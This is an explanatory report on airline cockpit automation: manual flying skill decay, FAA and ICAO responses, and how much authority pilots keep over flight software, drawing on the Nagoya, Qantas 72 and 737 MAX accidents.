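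Displays that show which problem is affecting the automation reduce *N*. On Air France 447, a message that the speed sensors disagreed would have pointed directly to the right procedure. The BEA recommended that EASA study such a dedicated warning. It also asked regulators to consider an angle-of-attack display, and to review why the stall warning stopped at very low speeds and why the flight director's bars reappeared without crew action.

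A gradual handover would spare the pilot from doing everything at once. If the automation lost its speed data, it could announce the problem and keep the wings level while the pilot took over pitch and thrust. On Air France 447, the struggle to control roll absorbed the pilot flying from the start, so even this partial help might have left him more attention for the climb. The risk is that the pilots may be unclear about what each of them, and the computer, is controlling. Such confusion helped cause the Asiana accident, so a partial handover needs a display that shows unmistakably which tasks remain automatic.

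The most valuable design may be a fallback mode that keeps the aircraft stable while the crew thinks. The A330's alternate law partly did this by roughly holding the flight path when nobody touched the stick. But the engines were at about 84 percent of their rated fan speed and level flight needed 95 percent, so the aircraft would eventually have slowed down. The pilots also would not have felt the increasing pull that signalled lost speed on Asiana 214, because an A330 in alternate law can slow into a stall without anyone pulling on the stick.

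A better fallback would apply the memorised pitch and thrust automatically, since the aircraft measures pitch with inertial sensors that do not depend on the speed probes. The computer would need a reliable way to identify the correct data. Crews re-engaged the autopilot during the event in seven earlier cases, and in two of those cases it relied on two matching speed readings that were both wrong. In 2010 EASA told crews to wait until the speeds had been consistent for 30 seconds before reconnecting the autopilot, because the aircraft might otherwise pitch suddenly.

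Manufacturers could test any of these designs by measuring *N* in ordinary airline pilots who do not know what is coming. They would need many more pilots than most of these studies used. If 20 pilots all take over in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 pilots with no failures.

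## What regulators found and how pilots are kept in practice

The FAA has studied pilots' dependence on automation since the 1990s. It now requires some manual practice in simulators but still only recommends hand flying on passenger flights. Other regulators have reached similar conclusions, mostly from accident reports and interviews, which are better at showing that a problem exists than how large it is.

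### From mode confusion to hand flying

The FAA began its first broad study after a 1994 crash at Nagoya, Japan, in which the pilots and the autopilot worked against each other. The study team, which included NASA staff and European regulators, reviewed accidents, incidents and research, and met airlines, manufacturers and pilots' associations. *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) reported that highly automated airliners generally had a better safety record than the generation before them. But pilots often told the team that the automation surprised them, and people raised concerns about mode awareness on every aircraft type in the study.

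The team therefore worried mainly about whether pilots understood the automation, and less about whether they could fly without it. It wanted airline manuals to give examples of when to engage or disconnect the autopilot. It also wanted the FAA to check every airliner's autopilot for ways it could bring the aircraft to a dangerous speed or attitude. The team blamed design, training and regulation together, and warned that fixing one problem alone might reduce safety.

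Loss of manual skill became a more prominent concern later. Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, concluded in *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (2004) that crews of highly automated aircraft lose manual flying skills, and that dependence on automation leads crews to accept what the aircraft is doing without monitoring it properly.

On 4 January 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert to airlines, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013). It recommended that pilots fly by hand when workload is low, including in cruise outside the high-altitude airspace that requires an autopilot, according to a summary by the business aviation association NBAA (2013). *Flight Path Management Recommendations* (2026), published by the airlines' trade association IATA, notes that the FAA had found an increase in manual handling errors in data from normal flights, incidents and accidents. The European regulator, EASA,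 issued its own bulletin the same year as the FAA alert, warning that continuous use of automation does not help pilots keep their manual skills, according to training recommendations that the FAA distributes.

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group published its report that September. According to the covering letter, the report has 29 findings and 18 recommendations, but the summary has only 28 numbered findings. The group identified manual handling errors as a factor in more than 60 percent of the 26 accidents it reviewed, and reduced situation awareness as a factor in more than half. In roughly a quarter, pilots were overconfident in the automation and sometimes reluctant to intervene.

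The group also interviewed 11 airlines and other operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation. Almost all mentioned a possible decline in manual skills, but few had direct evidence, because airlines do not usually collect data on those skills. Those interviewed also disagreed about which skills manual flying involves and how much skill is enough. Press accounts were more definite; Claims Journal (2013), for example, said the group had found that pilots had allowed their basic manual skills to erode.

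The group's first recommendation was that regulators set standards for manual flying. Pilots would get opportunities to practise, and their training and tests would cover the skills directly. Airline policies would support both. The group also expected the low accident rate to make new safety rules hard to justify on cost, which may help explain why so much of what followed was advice rather than rules.

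### The 2016 audit

Two senior members of Congress asked the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General to examine how well the FAA oversaw this training. The office's auditors picked nine of 81 airlines at random, ranging from United Airlines to small operators. They interviewed managers and pilots at those airlines and staff at the FAA offices that oversee them.

Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans that the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned pilot monitoring. That count is limited evidence, because a plan can cover monitoring without naming it, and eight of the nine airlines addressed it in courses on crew teamwork. Stronger evidence came from the FAA's own inspectors, who told the auditors they did not know how to assess monitoring beyond listening for the call-outs pilots make when something changes.

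The auditors found similar gaps in manual flying. Only two of the nine airlines analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two discouraged manual flight in normal conditions. One told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, but its senior managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

Simulator training did not necessarily make up for this. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots had to spend flying manually, and one airline encouraged crews to use full automation in the simulator. A pilot who conducted tests for the FAA said that most candidates "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to reduce the chance of an error while being graded.

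Nine airlines are enough to establish that these practices existed, but too few to establish how common they were. Two out of nine is compatible with a true share of about 3 to 60 percent.

The estimate that crews use automation for 90 percent of flight time came from senior FAA officials, who told the auditors that no industry-wide analysis had validated it. In 2026 IATA put the figure at 90 to 95 percent, without citing a measurement.

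The percentage of flight time flown by automation, even if accurate, would be a poor measure of how much pilots practise flying by hand. Suppose a pilot flies by hand for five minutes after take-off and five before landing. Automation then flies 83 percent of a one-hour flight and 98 percent of a ten-hour flight, although the pilot gets the same practice on each. Minutes of manual flight per pilot per month would be a more useful measure. Airlines could calculate it from recorded flight data if they also noted which pilot was flying.

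The auditors recommended that the FAA define measures airlines could use to train and evaluate pilot monitoring, and that it develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough training in manual flying.

The FAA partly accepted the first recommendation. It declined to base training on such measures, but promised guidance on the duties of the pilot monitoring by the end of January 2017. It accepted the second recommendation and pointed to a 2013 rule that added manual manoeuvres to simulator training. The auditors replied that the FAA had not shown how it knew those manoeuvres would be enough. They classed both recommendations as "open and unresolved" in the published audit, and it is unclear whether or how they later closed them.

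### Advice since the audit

Later in 2016, an industry committee that advises the FAA proposed in the FAA's *Recommendation 16-10* that airlines specify when pilots must use automation and otherwise expect them to take opportunities to fly by hand. The committee noted that policies varied widely, even among airlines that started from the same manufacturer's procedures.

A second FAA safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), built on the committee's work. It encourages airlines to let pilots hand-fly entire departures and arrivals, and potentially whole flights, at least periodically. The captain should decide case by case, considering the weather, terrain, traffic, time of day, the crew's experience and condition, and any aircraft fault.

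The FAA also advised against blanket rules, such as a ban on manual flight at night, and against quotas that lack scientific support, such as ten hours of manual flying a month. In the study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, short-haul pilots made about 16 landings a month and long-haul pilots about three. If each of those flights included ten minutes of manual flying, the short-haul pilots would get about 2 hours 40 minutes a month and the long-haul pilots half an hour. A ten-hour quota would be nearly four times the short-haul total and 20 times the long-haul total. Nobody has established how quickly the skills fade, so there is little evidence for any other number either.

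In 2019 the United States, joined by Canada, Peru, and Trinidad and Tobago, submitted *Pilot Training Improvements to Address Automation Dependency* to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets global aviation standards. The four countries asked ICAO to find out how widespread pilots' dependency on automation was and whether its standards needed to change. They pointed out that the standards left out many of the simulator manoeuvres that the FAA considered useful.

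Pierobon reported in *Training Highlights from ICAO A40* that ICAO's work programme suggested it would take up the subject. *ICAO Study*, by Massy-Beresford and Broderick, reports that an ICAO working group found that training and guidance had not kept pace with flight deck technology, leaving many pilots too reliant on automation and weak in basic hand flying. This finding supports the American concern, though the four countries had asked for more than a description of the problem.

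The FAA released a draft of more detailed guidance in February 2022, according to the American paper *Update on U.S. Flight Path Management Advisory Circular* (2022). It issued the final version, an advisory circular on flightpath management, on 21 November 2022 and lists it as active. The circular covers manual flying, automation, monitoring, and control of the aircraft's energy (its combination of speed and height) in one framework. This returns to the broad approach of 1996, when the FAA's team warned against treating the problems separately.

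Much of the circular repeats the 2017 alert, but the FAA added advice for pilots who get little practice. Long-haul flights carry extra pilots so that crew members can rest, so each pilot gets fewer take-offs and landings. The FAA wants airlines to give these pilots regular time flying by hand, and to plan how pilots regain their skills after an absence.

A July 2025 working paper for ICAO called for improvements to competency-based pilot training, in which instructors assess broad abilities rather than a fixed list of manoeuvres. IATA's 2026 guidance takes the same approach. It reports that airline policies still range from using full automation at all times to encouraging manual flight when workload is low. The auditors had found much the same inconsistency a decade earlier.

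### The November 2026 warning to private pilots

The newest American warning concerns general aviation, which is largely private flying in small aircraft. The General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, a joint FAA and industry group, ran a campaign in November 2025. Its *Overreliance on Automation* (2025) reported that reliance on automation may have contributed to a significant number of fatal loss-of-control accidents.

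On 16 November 2026 the committee published a briefing on accidents in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground or an obstacle. Its outreach text, *Avoiding Controlled Flight Into Terrain Accidents* (2026), emphasises training and recent practice for flying in mountains. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) summarises the briefing. General aviation typically has about 40 such accidents a year, roughly half of them fatal. The committee warned that an autopilot can hide ice on the wings, a fuel imbalance or a faulty sensor by holding the aircraft's height or heading, and that some autopilots in small aircraft do not account for terrain. It advised pilots to learn their system's limits, know how to disconnect it quickly and practise flying by hand.

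Walsh gives no count of the accidents in which automation played a part. In a committee study of 41 accidents, 11 pilots who were flying by sight continued into cloud or poor visibility, and all 11 accidents were fatal. Deciding to turn back would have helped those pilots more than smoother hand flying. The findings also apply poorly to airliners, which have two pilots and must carry terrain warning systems. But an autopilot masks a developing fault in the same way on airliners as on the aircraft studied.

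### What the 60 and 92 percent figures measure

People arguing for more hand flying often cite two accident statistics. The working group's report is the origin of the claim that manual errors, or even automation itself, cause 60 percent of accidents. The other figure, 92 percent, comes from the 2019 paper to ICAO, which cites an update of the working group's analysis. Both figures describe accidents that analysts selected because they involved control of the flight path, so neither is a share of all accidents.

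| Share | Accidents included | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 60% | 26 accidents relevant to flight path systems, after the 1996 report and with final reports by July 2009 | A manual handling error was a factor |
| 92% | Accidents worldwide related to flight path management, 2009–2016 | A manual flight error caused or contributed to the accident |
| 23% (63 of 270) | All fatal accidents in IATA's records, 2005–2025 | An error in manual handling or use of the primary flight controls |

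The choice of accidents alone could explain much of the gap between 92 and 23 percent. If a quarter of all accidents concerned flight path management and 92 percent of those involved a manual error, manual errors would occur in 23 percent of the total. IATA did not derive its figure that way, and it counted only fatal accidents, but the example shows that the two numbers need not conflict.

The working group also defined manual handling errors broadly. Its definition included flying too fast, too slow or off the path, as well as setting the flaps, speed brakes or engine power wrongly, missing a taxiway, and failing to stop short of a runway. Some of the errors in the accidents were mistakes in managing the autothrottle. More hand flying would not obviously prevent a pilot from choosing the wrong flap setting. The 2019 paper does not define the term or give the number of accidents behind its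 92 percent.

Pilots fly by hand mainly near the ground, where they have little height in which to recover from a mistake. Accidents would therefore involve many manual errors even if every pilot were in perfect practice, so the figures also don't show that manual flying is unusually dangerous.

The two numbers also should not be read as a rise from 60 to 92 percent. The share of accidents involving a problem can grow while the number of those accidents falls. If manual errors contribute to 40 of 100 accidents in one decade and 28 of 40 in the next, their share rises from 40 to 70 percent, but there are 12 fewer such accidents.

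Most importantly, neither figure measures skill decay, because manual errors have other causes too. In the working group's accidents, manual errors tended to occur alongside inadequate training, poor crew coordination and failures to cross-check. A direct test would compare the recent hand-flying of the pilots in these accidents with that of other pilots on similar flights. IATA's data suggest that other abilities matter at least as much. In the 35 fatal accidents it recorded from 2020 to 2025, weaknesses in communication, teamwork, decision-making and situation awareness were more common than weaknesses in controlling the flight path, either by hand or through automation.

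Later accounts left out many of these qualifications. AVweb's *Automation Erodes Pilot Skills* linked the 60 percent to reliance on automation, although the working group found overreliance in only about a quarter of the accidents. Airline Pilot Central's *FAA Claims Pilots Do Not Know How To Fly* turned the second figure into 92 percent of all aviation accidents, and said they had occurred when pilots took over manually. AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency* cites a different 92 percent, the share of survey respondents who wanted training to put more emphasis on unexpected changes between automatic and manual flight.

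### What airlines must do and what they may choose

US rules require an airline pilot to have made at least three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days, either in the aircraft type or in an approved simulator. This minimum is low. Long-haul first officers in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study averaged 2.4 landings a month, or about seven in 90 days. That is more than twice the minimum, yet long-haul pilots still flew less accurately than short-haul pilots.

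The other main requirement is simulator training in additional manual manoeuvres. The FAA published this rule in November 2013 but gave airlines until 2019 to comply. An advisory circular, by contrast, has no legal force, and an airline can meet the underlying rules in another way.

| Practice | Status in the US |
|---|---|
| Three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type every 90 days | Binding, but a simulator counts |
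| Simulator training in hand-flown departures and arrivals, slow flight, stalls, upsets, unreliable airspeed and bounced landings | Binding |
| Monitoring by the pilot who is not flying | Binding, but the 2013 rule did not require airlines to evaluate it |
| Hand-flown departures and arrivals on passenger flights | Advice |
| Practice with different combinations of autopilot, autothrottle and flight director | Advice |
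| Simulator tests in which the pilot does not know what is coming | Advice |

The binding rules cover several of the situations that crews failed to handle in earlier accidents, such as the unreliable airspeed and stall on Air France 447. But they ensure only that a pilot has performed a manoeuvre, not that the pilot keeps the skill between sessions. Regular practice on the line might maintain the skill, but it is voluntary. When the auditors asked, the FAA had not determined whether its 2013 alert had increased such practice.

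### The costs of practice on passenger flights

Manual flying leaves the pilot flying with less attention for planning. The pilot monitoring typically sets the headings and altitudes that the pilot flying would otherwise set, and also handles the radio and checklists. The pilot monitoring must also watch the flight path more closely, because a person drifts off it more easily than an autopilot does. One pilot's practice therefore makes it harder for the other to catch mistakes. The FAA recommends that airlines train both pilots to manage workload during manual flight.

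Hand flying is also less precise, especially without the flight director, as Casner and colleagues found. A 10-knot deviation may only waste a little fuel on a quiet day, but in busy airspace it may bring the aircraft closer to the one ahead. The working group credited automation with improving fuel efficiency and flight-path accuracy.

Airspace rules restrict practice further. Because autopilot is required above 29,000 feet, the FAA's suggestion to hand fly in cruise hardly applies to most jets. Lower down, airports increasingly use arrival and departure routes that rely on satellite navigation. The FAA had introduced more than 1,550 of these routes by the time of the audit. Seven of the country's ten busiest airports significantly increased their number of satellite-based arrival routes between 2010 and 2013.

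These routes do not always rule out hand flying. Some approval rules require the aircraft to have a working flight management system but let the airline decide how its pilots use the automation. A pilot could steer by hand while following the flight director, though that would do little to maintain the thinking skills that seem to fade fastest.

The safest conditions for practicing hand flying may also teach pilots the least. Flying by hand on a clear morning at a quiet airport adds little risk, especially with the flight director and autothrottle on, but it hardly resembles taking over in cloud with a failed instrument. Practicing in harder conditions would prepare pilots better but put passengers at more risk. The FAA's case-by-case approach lets captains choose flights between these extremes, but it also lets a captain who dislikes hand flying avoid it by always judging the conditions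 unsuitable.

None of the American reviews estimated how much risk an additional hand-flown approach adds, so airlines cannot yet weigh it against the benefit. They could start by comparing recorded flight data from hand-flown and automated approaches. Captains choose the easier days for hand flying, so the comparison would have to adjust for weather, traffic and the pilots' experience.

### What simulators can replace

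In a simulator, pilots can practise what no airline would attempt in service, such as a stall or a double engine failure, without endangering passengers. They can also practise more in less time, because an instructor can return the aircraft to a point ten miles from the runway after each landing. Six approaches in an hour would match about two months of landings for a long-haul pilot. One operator told the working group that it was paying for an extra simulator session for every pilot and revising its policy to encourage more hand flying. Airbus announced in 2014 that pilots learning to fly its new A350 would spend their first simulator session on manual flying, before the course introduced the automation.

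Missed approaches are worth practising in the simulator because pilots rarely fly them in service and often fly them imperfectly. Observers on ordinary flights found that crews who abandoned an unstable approach exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps, 98 percent of the time. Pilots told the working group that the manoeuvre is difficult even with all engines working. A lightly loaded aircraft at high power climbs fast and may have to level off almost at once, while the pilots are retracting the flaps and the automation is changing modes.

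Trainers told the working group that the simulator exercises pilots had to fly by hand were familiar and repetitive, so a good result might show only that the pilot had learned the exercise. The FAA's 2022 circular recommends adding unexpected tasks, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the flight director, autothrottle or guidance from a controller. Such an approach would test judgement of height, speed and distance as well as handling. The recommendation fits the evidence that unpredictable training prepares pilots better for surprises.

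Simulator sessions, even varied ones, happen only occasionally, whereas a pilot could fly by hand every week on passenger flights. Real flights also include traffic, changing weather, fatigue and controllers who alter the plan, which take effort to reproduce in a simulator. The simulator is better for rare emergencies and for first attempts at a difficult task. For routine accuracy, the choice depends on how quickly the skill fades. If it lasts three months, four short simulator sessions a year could maintain it at no risk to passengers. If it fades within weeks, an airline would need either far more simulator time or regular hand flying on passenger flights.

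## Who has the final say, the pilot or the software

Even a well-practised pilot can intervene only if the aircraft responds to the pilot's commands. Pilots can disconnect an autopilot almost instantly. But other software can also move the control surfaces, and crews may have no quick way to stop it or may not know it is there.

### How a pilot overrides automation

The simplest override is the autopilot disconnect button. The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), a guide for manufacturers, recommends that pilots be able to find the button without looking and press it without shifting their grip.

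Pilots can push or pull against an autopilot while it is engaged. The FAA recommends that the autopilot disconnect when a pilot applies significant force to the controls. On some aircraft the threshold is about 25 pounds at the control column, which a pilot is unlikely to apply by accident while climbing into the seat. Some manufacturers set a higher threshold for approach and landing. Pilots can override the autothrottle by moving the thrust levers with one hand.

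Software outside the autopilot is harder to stop than the autopilot itself. On a Boeing 737, two cutout switches between the pilots disconnect the electric motor that trims the tail. On an Airbus, the crew can switch off individual flight control computers. They can also remove most of the envelope protection by switching off two of the three units that supply air data. Pilots rarely do either, and they first have to work out which unit is at fault.

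### Hard and soft limits

Airbus and Boeing both build envelope protection into their fly-by-wire airliners, but Boeing gives the pilot more power to override it. Airbus uses hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed with the sidestick in normal operation. Boeing uses soft limits on the 777 and 787. The controls become heavier near the limit, but a pilot who applies enough force can go beyond it.

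A pilot may have to turn sharply away from a mountain without losing height. In a level turn at bank angle *φ*, the wings must carry 1/cos *φ* times the aircraft's weight, and this multiple is the load in *g*.

| Bank | Load in a level turn | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1.15 *g* | Stays there if the pilot lets go | Stays there if the pilot lets go |
| 45° | 1.41 *g* | Rolls back to 33° unless the pilot holds the stick over | Rolls back to 30° unless the pilot holds the wheel against extra force |
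| 67° | 2.56 *g* | The most that full sidestick will give | Possible with force |
| 75° | 3.86 *g* | Not possible | Possible with force |

The pilot's extra freedom in the 777 is of little use in this turn. Designers build airliners to carry 2.5 *g* in normal use and to survive one and a half times that, or 3.75 *g*. A level turn at 75 degrees would exceed both limits. Both aircraft will make the turn at the angles a pilot might need.

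The best argument for hard limits is that they let a frightened pilot use all of the aircraft's performance immediately. A pilot about to hit a hillside can pull the sidestick fully back, and the software holds the wing just short of a stall. With soft limits, the pilot has to find that point by feel and stay there. In comments attached to the NTSB's accident report on US Airways 1549, the BEA said this kind of protection had helped.

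The best argument for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency, and a pilot may need to damage the aircraft to save it. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific. Its crew pulled out at about 5 *g*, twice the design limit, and landed with a badly damaged tail. With a hard limit of 2.5 *g*, they would have needed more height to recover. But the 747 had no envelope protection, and a limit on bank angle might have kept it from rolling into the dive.

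A soft limit also lets the pilot override software that is acting on false data, but this helps only if the pilot realises that the data is false. A pilot who is wrong about the situation can push through a soft limit just as easily. Accidents in which the choice between a soft and a hard limit affects the outcome are so rare that accident rates are unlikely to show which is safer.

### Nagoya: the pilot against the autopilot

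On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was flying the approach to Nagoya, Japan, by hand and accidentally triggered the go lever at about 1,070 feet. Pilots use this lever to abandon a landing. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the official Japanese account, attributes the error partly to the lever's design, because a pilot could trigger it while moving the thrust levers normally.

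The flight director changed to go-around mode and thrust increased. The captain noticed and told the first officer to cancel the mode, but they did not manage to. Selecting the landing mode, the obvious choice, did not cancel it. Thirteen seconds after the slip, one of the pilots engaged the autopilots, possibly to return to the descent path. The autopilots were still in go-around mode, so they commanded a climb.

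The first officer pushed the control column forward to descend, which moved the elevators, the hinged rear part of the horizontal tail. But the autopilot tilted the stabiliser, the much larger front part, to raise the nose. The harder the first officer pushed, the further the autopilot tilted the stabiliser the other way. Within about 20 seconds, the stabiliser had reached its nose-up limit.

A force of about 33 pounds on the column would have disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but no amount of force would do so in landing and go-around modes at low altitude. Airbus had meant the override to protect pilots from a malfunctioning autopilot, and the manual warned that the stabiliser would keep moving against them. But the Japanese investigators found the manual hard to understand. They thought the captain, who had flown the 747, may have believed that pilots could safely keep overriding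 the autopilot.

The crew disconnected the autopilots about 12 seconds after the stabiliser reached its stop, but the stabiliser stayed there. As the aircraft slowed, an envelope protection function added full thrust to prevent a stall. Because the engines were mounted under the wings, the added thrust pushed the nose up and helped cause a stall. The captain took over and eventually tried to climb away. The nose rose to 52 degrees, the speed fell to 78 knots and the aircraft crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people aboard.

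Four months later, the NTSB (1994) wrote to the FAA that the accident would probably not have happened if pushing the column had disconnected the autopilot, or if the crew had been alerted that the stabiliser was moving. Airbus had removed a sound that gave such an alert while the autopilot was engaged. The NTSB also described an Airbus A310 that pitched up violently three times near Moscow in 1991 after its crew, too, unknowingly fought the autopilot.

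Airbus had offered a software change in June 1993 that let pilots disconnect the autopilot above 400 feet by applying force to the control column. Airbus classed the change as recommended rather than mandatory, so China Airlines planned to install it whenever the computers next needed repair. Regulators made it mandatory after the accident.

The first officer was already flying by hand when the trouble started. More hand flying might have helped this crew after the autopilots disconnected, but they mainly lacked an understanding of one unusual mode. The Japanese commission doubted that training could fully solve that problem and asked the French authorities to review the design, taking into account how pilots behave under stress.

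### Qantas 72: protection acting on false data

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began to send false values. The autopilot disconnected and the captain took control. Two minutes later, the nose dropped without any command from the captain.

The ATSB's *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011) traces the drop to the way the flight control computers handled angle of attack:

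1. The computers normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and compared all three sensors for consistency.
2. If sensor 1 or 2 suddenly disagreed with the others, the computers ignored both and kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. When the 1.2 seconds were up, they accepted the next average once, without checking it.

The faulty unit sent two false spikes of 50.6 degrees, 1.2 seconds apart, so the computers accepted the second. If the true angle was about 2 degrees, the average of the true and false readings would have been about 26, far beyond the angle at which the aircraft stalls. The computers lowered the nose, as they should in a real stall.

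Using the middle value of the three would have excluded the spike. Airbus had avoided that method for angle of attack because sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the aircraft. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same way, and the middle value would then come from one of them instead of the accurate sensor.

The captain pulled back on the sidestick immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It descended 690 feet before the captain could begin to climb back. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again, less steeply, and the aircraft again did not respond to the sidestick for at least two seconds. The crew received a stream of stall and overspeed warnings, most of them false, which they could not silence, but no message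 that explained the danger.

Of these cases, Qantas 72 most clearly supports giving pilots more authority, because the captain knew what to do and could not do it. But a soft limit would probably not have prevented most of the injuries. The false command threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling, and it lasted less than two seconds, which is too short for any pilot to reliably notice and counter it.

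A better remedy was to correct the software, and Airbus redesigned the calculation so that false data from one unit could no longer affect it (ATSB, 2011). The failure was the only known case of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, and the ATSB thought the fault very unlikely to have caused anything worse. That record has to be weighed against the stalls the same protection has prevented, though nobody has counted them.

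### The 737 MAX: software the pilots did not know about

The Boeing 737 MAX has neither the hard nor the soft limits described above, because cables still connect its control column to the elevators. But its engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser to lower the nose. MCAS activated only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up.

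The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original design of MCAS. A high reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor was enough to activate it. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS activated again five seconds after they released the switches. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. According to *Flying*, it also provided no specific training because it expected pilots to treat a malfunction as runaway trim, a failure they already knew.

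On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagreed. After the crew raised the flaps, the MCAS software lowered the nose for ten seconds, and the crew trimmed it back up. This cycle occurred more than 20 times over the last six minutes. The crew then stopped fully correcting the trim, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

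A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They noticed that the trim was moving by itself, used the cutout switches and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. So even pilots who had never heard of MCAS could survive the fault. But after landing, the captain reported the speed and altitude alerts and not the runaway trim, so the next crew had to diagnose the problem themselves.

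On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered that the flight manual include a description of the symptoms and an instruction to use the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, the reading from the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off. MCAS activated twice, and the crew then used the switches, as the FAA had instructed.

By then the aircraft was badly out of trim and flying fast. With the motor off, the pilots could trim only by turning a wheel by hand, and at high speed the air pressing on the tail can make the wheel too stiff to turn. The first officer tried and said it was not working. Both pilots had to keep pulling to hold the nose up. About half a minute before the crash, they appear to have switched the motor back on to use the electric trim. MCAS activated again, and all 157 people aboard died.

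In 1994 the NTSB contrasted the Airbus that crashed at Nagoya with Boeing and Douglas aircraft, which had several safeguards to stop the trim from working against the pilot. One was a switch that stopped the stabiliser motor when the pilot moved the column the other way. Earlier 737s had this switch, but Boeing made the MCAS software bypass it because MCAS was meant to lower the nose while a pilot was pulling back.

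### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. Its safety assessment relied on four assumptions about pilots, which FAA guidance allowed.

| Boeing assumed that pilots | In the accidents |
|---|---|
| Would readily recognise the unwanted movement and counter it with the normal controls | Both crews faced a stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude displays at the same time |
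| Would need no exceptional skill or strength | The Ethiopian crew had to pull continuously and could not trim by hand |
| Would immediately trim away any extra force | The Lion Air crew did so repeatedly, and MCAS moved the trim back each time |
| Would follow the memorised procedure | The Lion Air crew did not use the cutout switches. The Ethiopian crew did, but apparently switched them back |

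Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the failed sensor or the alarms it would set off. According to HeraldNet, Dana Schulze, who was in charge of aviation safety at the NTSB, said that Boeing's simulator tests had never covered the situation the crews actually faced.

These assumptions determined how safe the system had to be. Because Boeing expected pilots to cope, it classed an unwanted activation as "major" rather than "catastrophic". A major failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion. If a system failed as often as the major class allows and one crew in 100 did not recover, it would cause a crash every 10 million hours, 100 times more often than the catastrophic standard permits. To meet that standard, no more than one crew in 10,000 could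 fail to recover, but two of the three crews who faced this fault did.

In a 1996 study, the FAA had already written that designers' and regulators' assumptions about pilot behaviour seemed to need reassessment, partly because crews had engaged the autopilot to escape trouble, as at Nagoya. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found no satisfactory way to estimate how likely a crew was to make a mistake with a given design.

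Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019. Air101 (2019) reported that Boeing first planned to stop MCAS from acting repeatedly. In the version the FAA approved in November 2020, the software compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree by more than a few degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser so far that the pilot cannot hold the nose up with the column alone. The FAA also required MAX pilots to complete simulator training before they returned to the aircraft.

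### When authority is real

In all these accidents except Qantas 72, the crew had a control that could stop the software. Formal authority is of little use, however, if the pilot does not know that the system exists, cannot tell that it is causing the problem, or lacks the strength or time to act, and these obstacles differed from case to case.

| Condition | Nagoya | Qantas 72 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
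|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pilots know the system and how it behaves | Only partly | Yes, but not this fault | No | Probably, from the FAA's order |
| They can tell that it is acting | No | Only after the nose drops | They feel the trim move but do not identify the cause | Yes |
| They have a control that stops it | Yes | Not for about two seconds | Yes | Yes |
| They are strong enough to fly the aircraft afterwards | Only before the stabiliser moves far | Yes | Yes, until the last few activations | Doubtful |
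| They have time | Yes, at first | No | Yes | Very little |

A soft limit meets only the third condition. The others depend on manuals, displays and training, and on how much the software can do before a pilot reacts. The fourth is easy to overlook. Switching a system off does not undo what it has already done, and the Nagoya and Ethiopian aircraft were already far out of trim when their crews switched the automation off.

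Designers can make a pilot's authority more effective by limiting how far and how quickly the software moves a control surface, and how many times it can do so before a pilot has to approve. Any of these limits might have helped at Nagoya or on the MAX. But a protection that a pilot can easily overpower may be too weak to stop a real stall. Cross-checking the sensors avoids this trade-off by restricting the software only when the data is doubtful, but the cross-check can also be flawed, as it was on Qantas 72.

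### What certification rules require

The FAA had traditionally certified autopilots on the basis that they reduced workload and left the crew fully responsible for the flight path (Federal Register, 1999). Its tests therefore focused on autopilot failures, but the autopilot in the Nagoya crash was working as designed.

AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006) reports that the FAA's 2006 amendments added requirements on override, speed protection and cockpit displays, and brought American rules closer to what the NTSB wanted and European regulators already used. EASA's *NPA No 18-2006* (2006) proposed updating the European rule in turn, to minimise the remaining differences.

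The current US federal regulation, *Flight guidance system* (eCFR), forbids an autopilot from creating a potential hazard when the crew applies force to the controls. The autopilot may stay engaged against that force only if the result is safe. Under the FAA's guidance, for example, the automatic trim should not oppose the pilot in a way that makes the aircraft move dangerously once the autopilot disconnects, a situation that closely matches Nagoya. The rule also requires designers to minimise crew errors and confusion, and to show which mode is active by more than the position of a switch.

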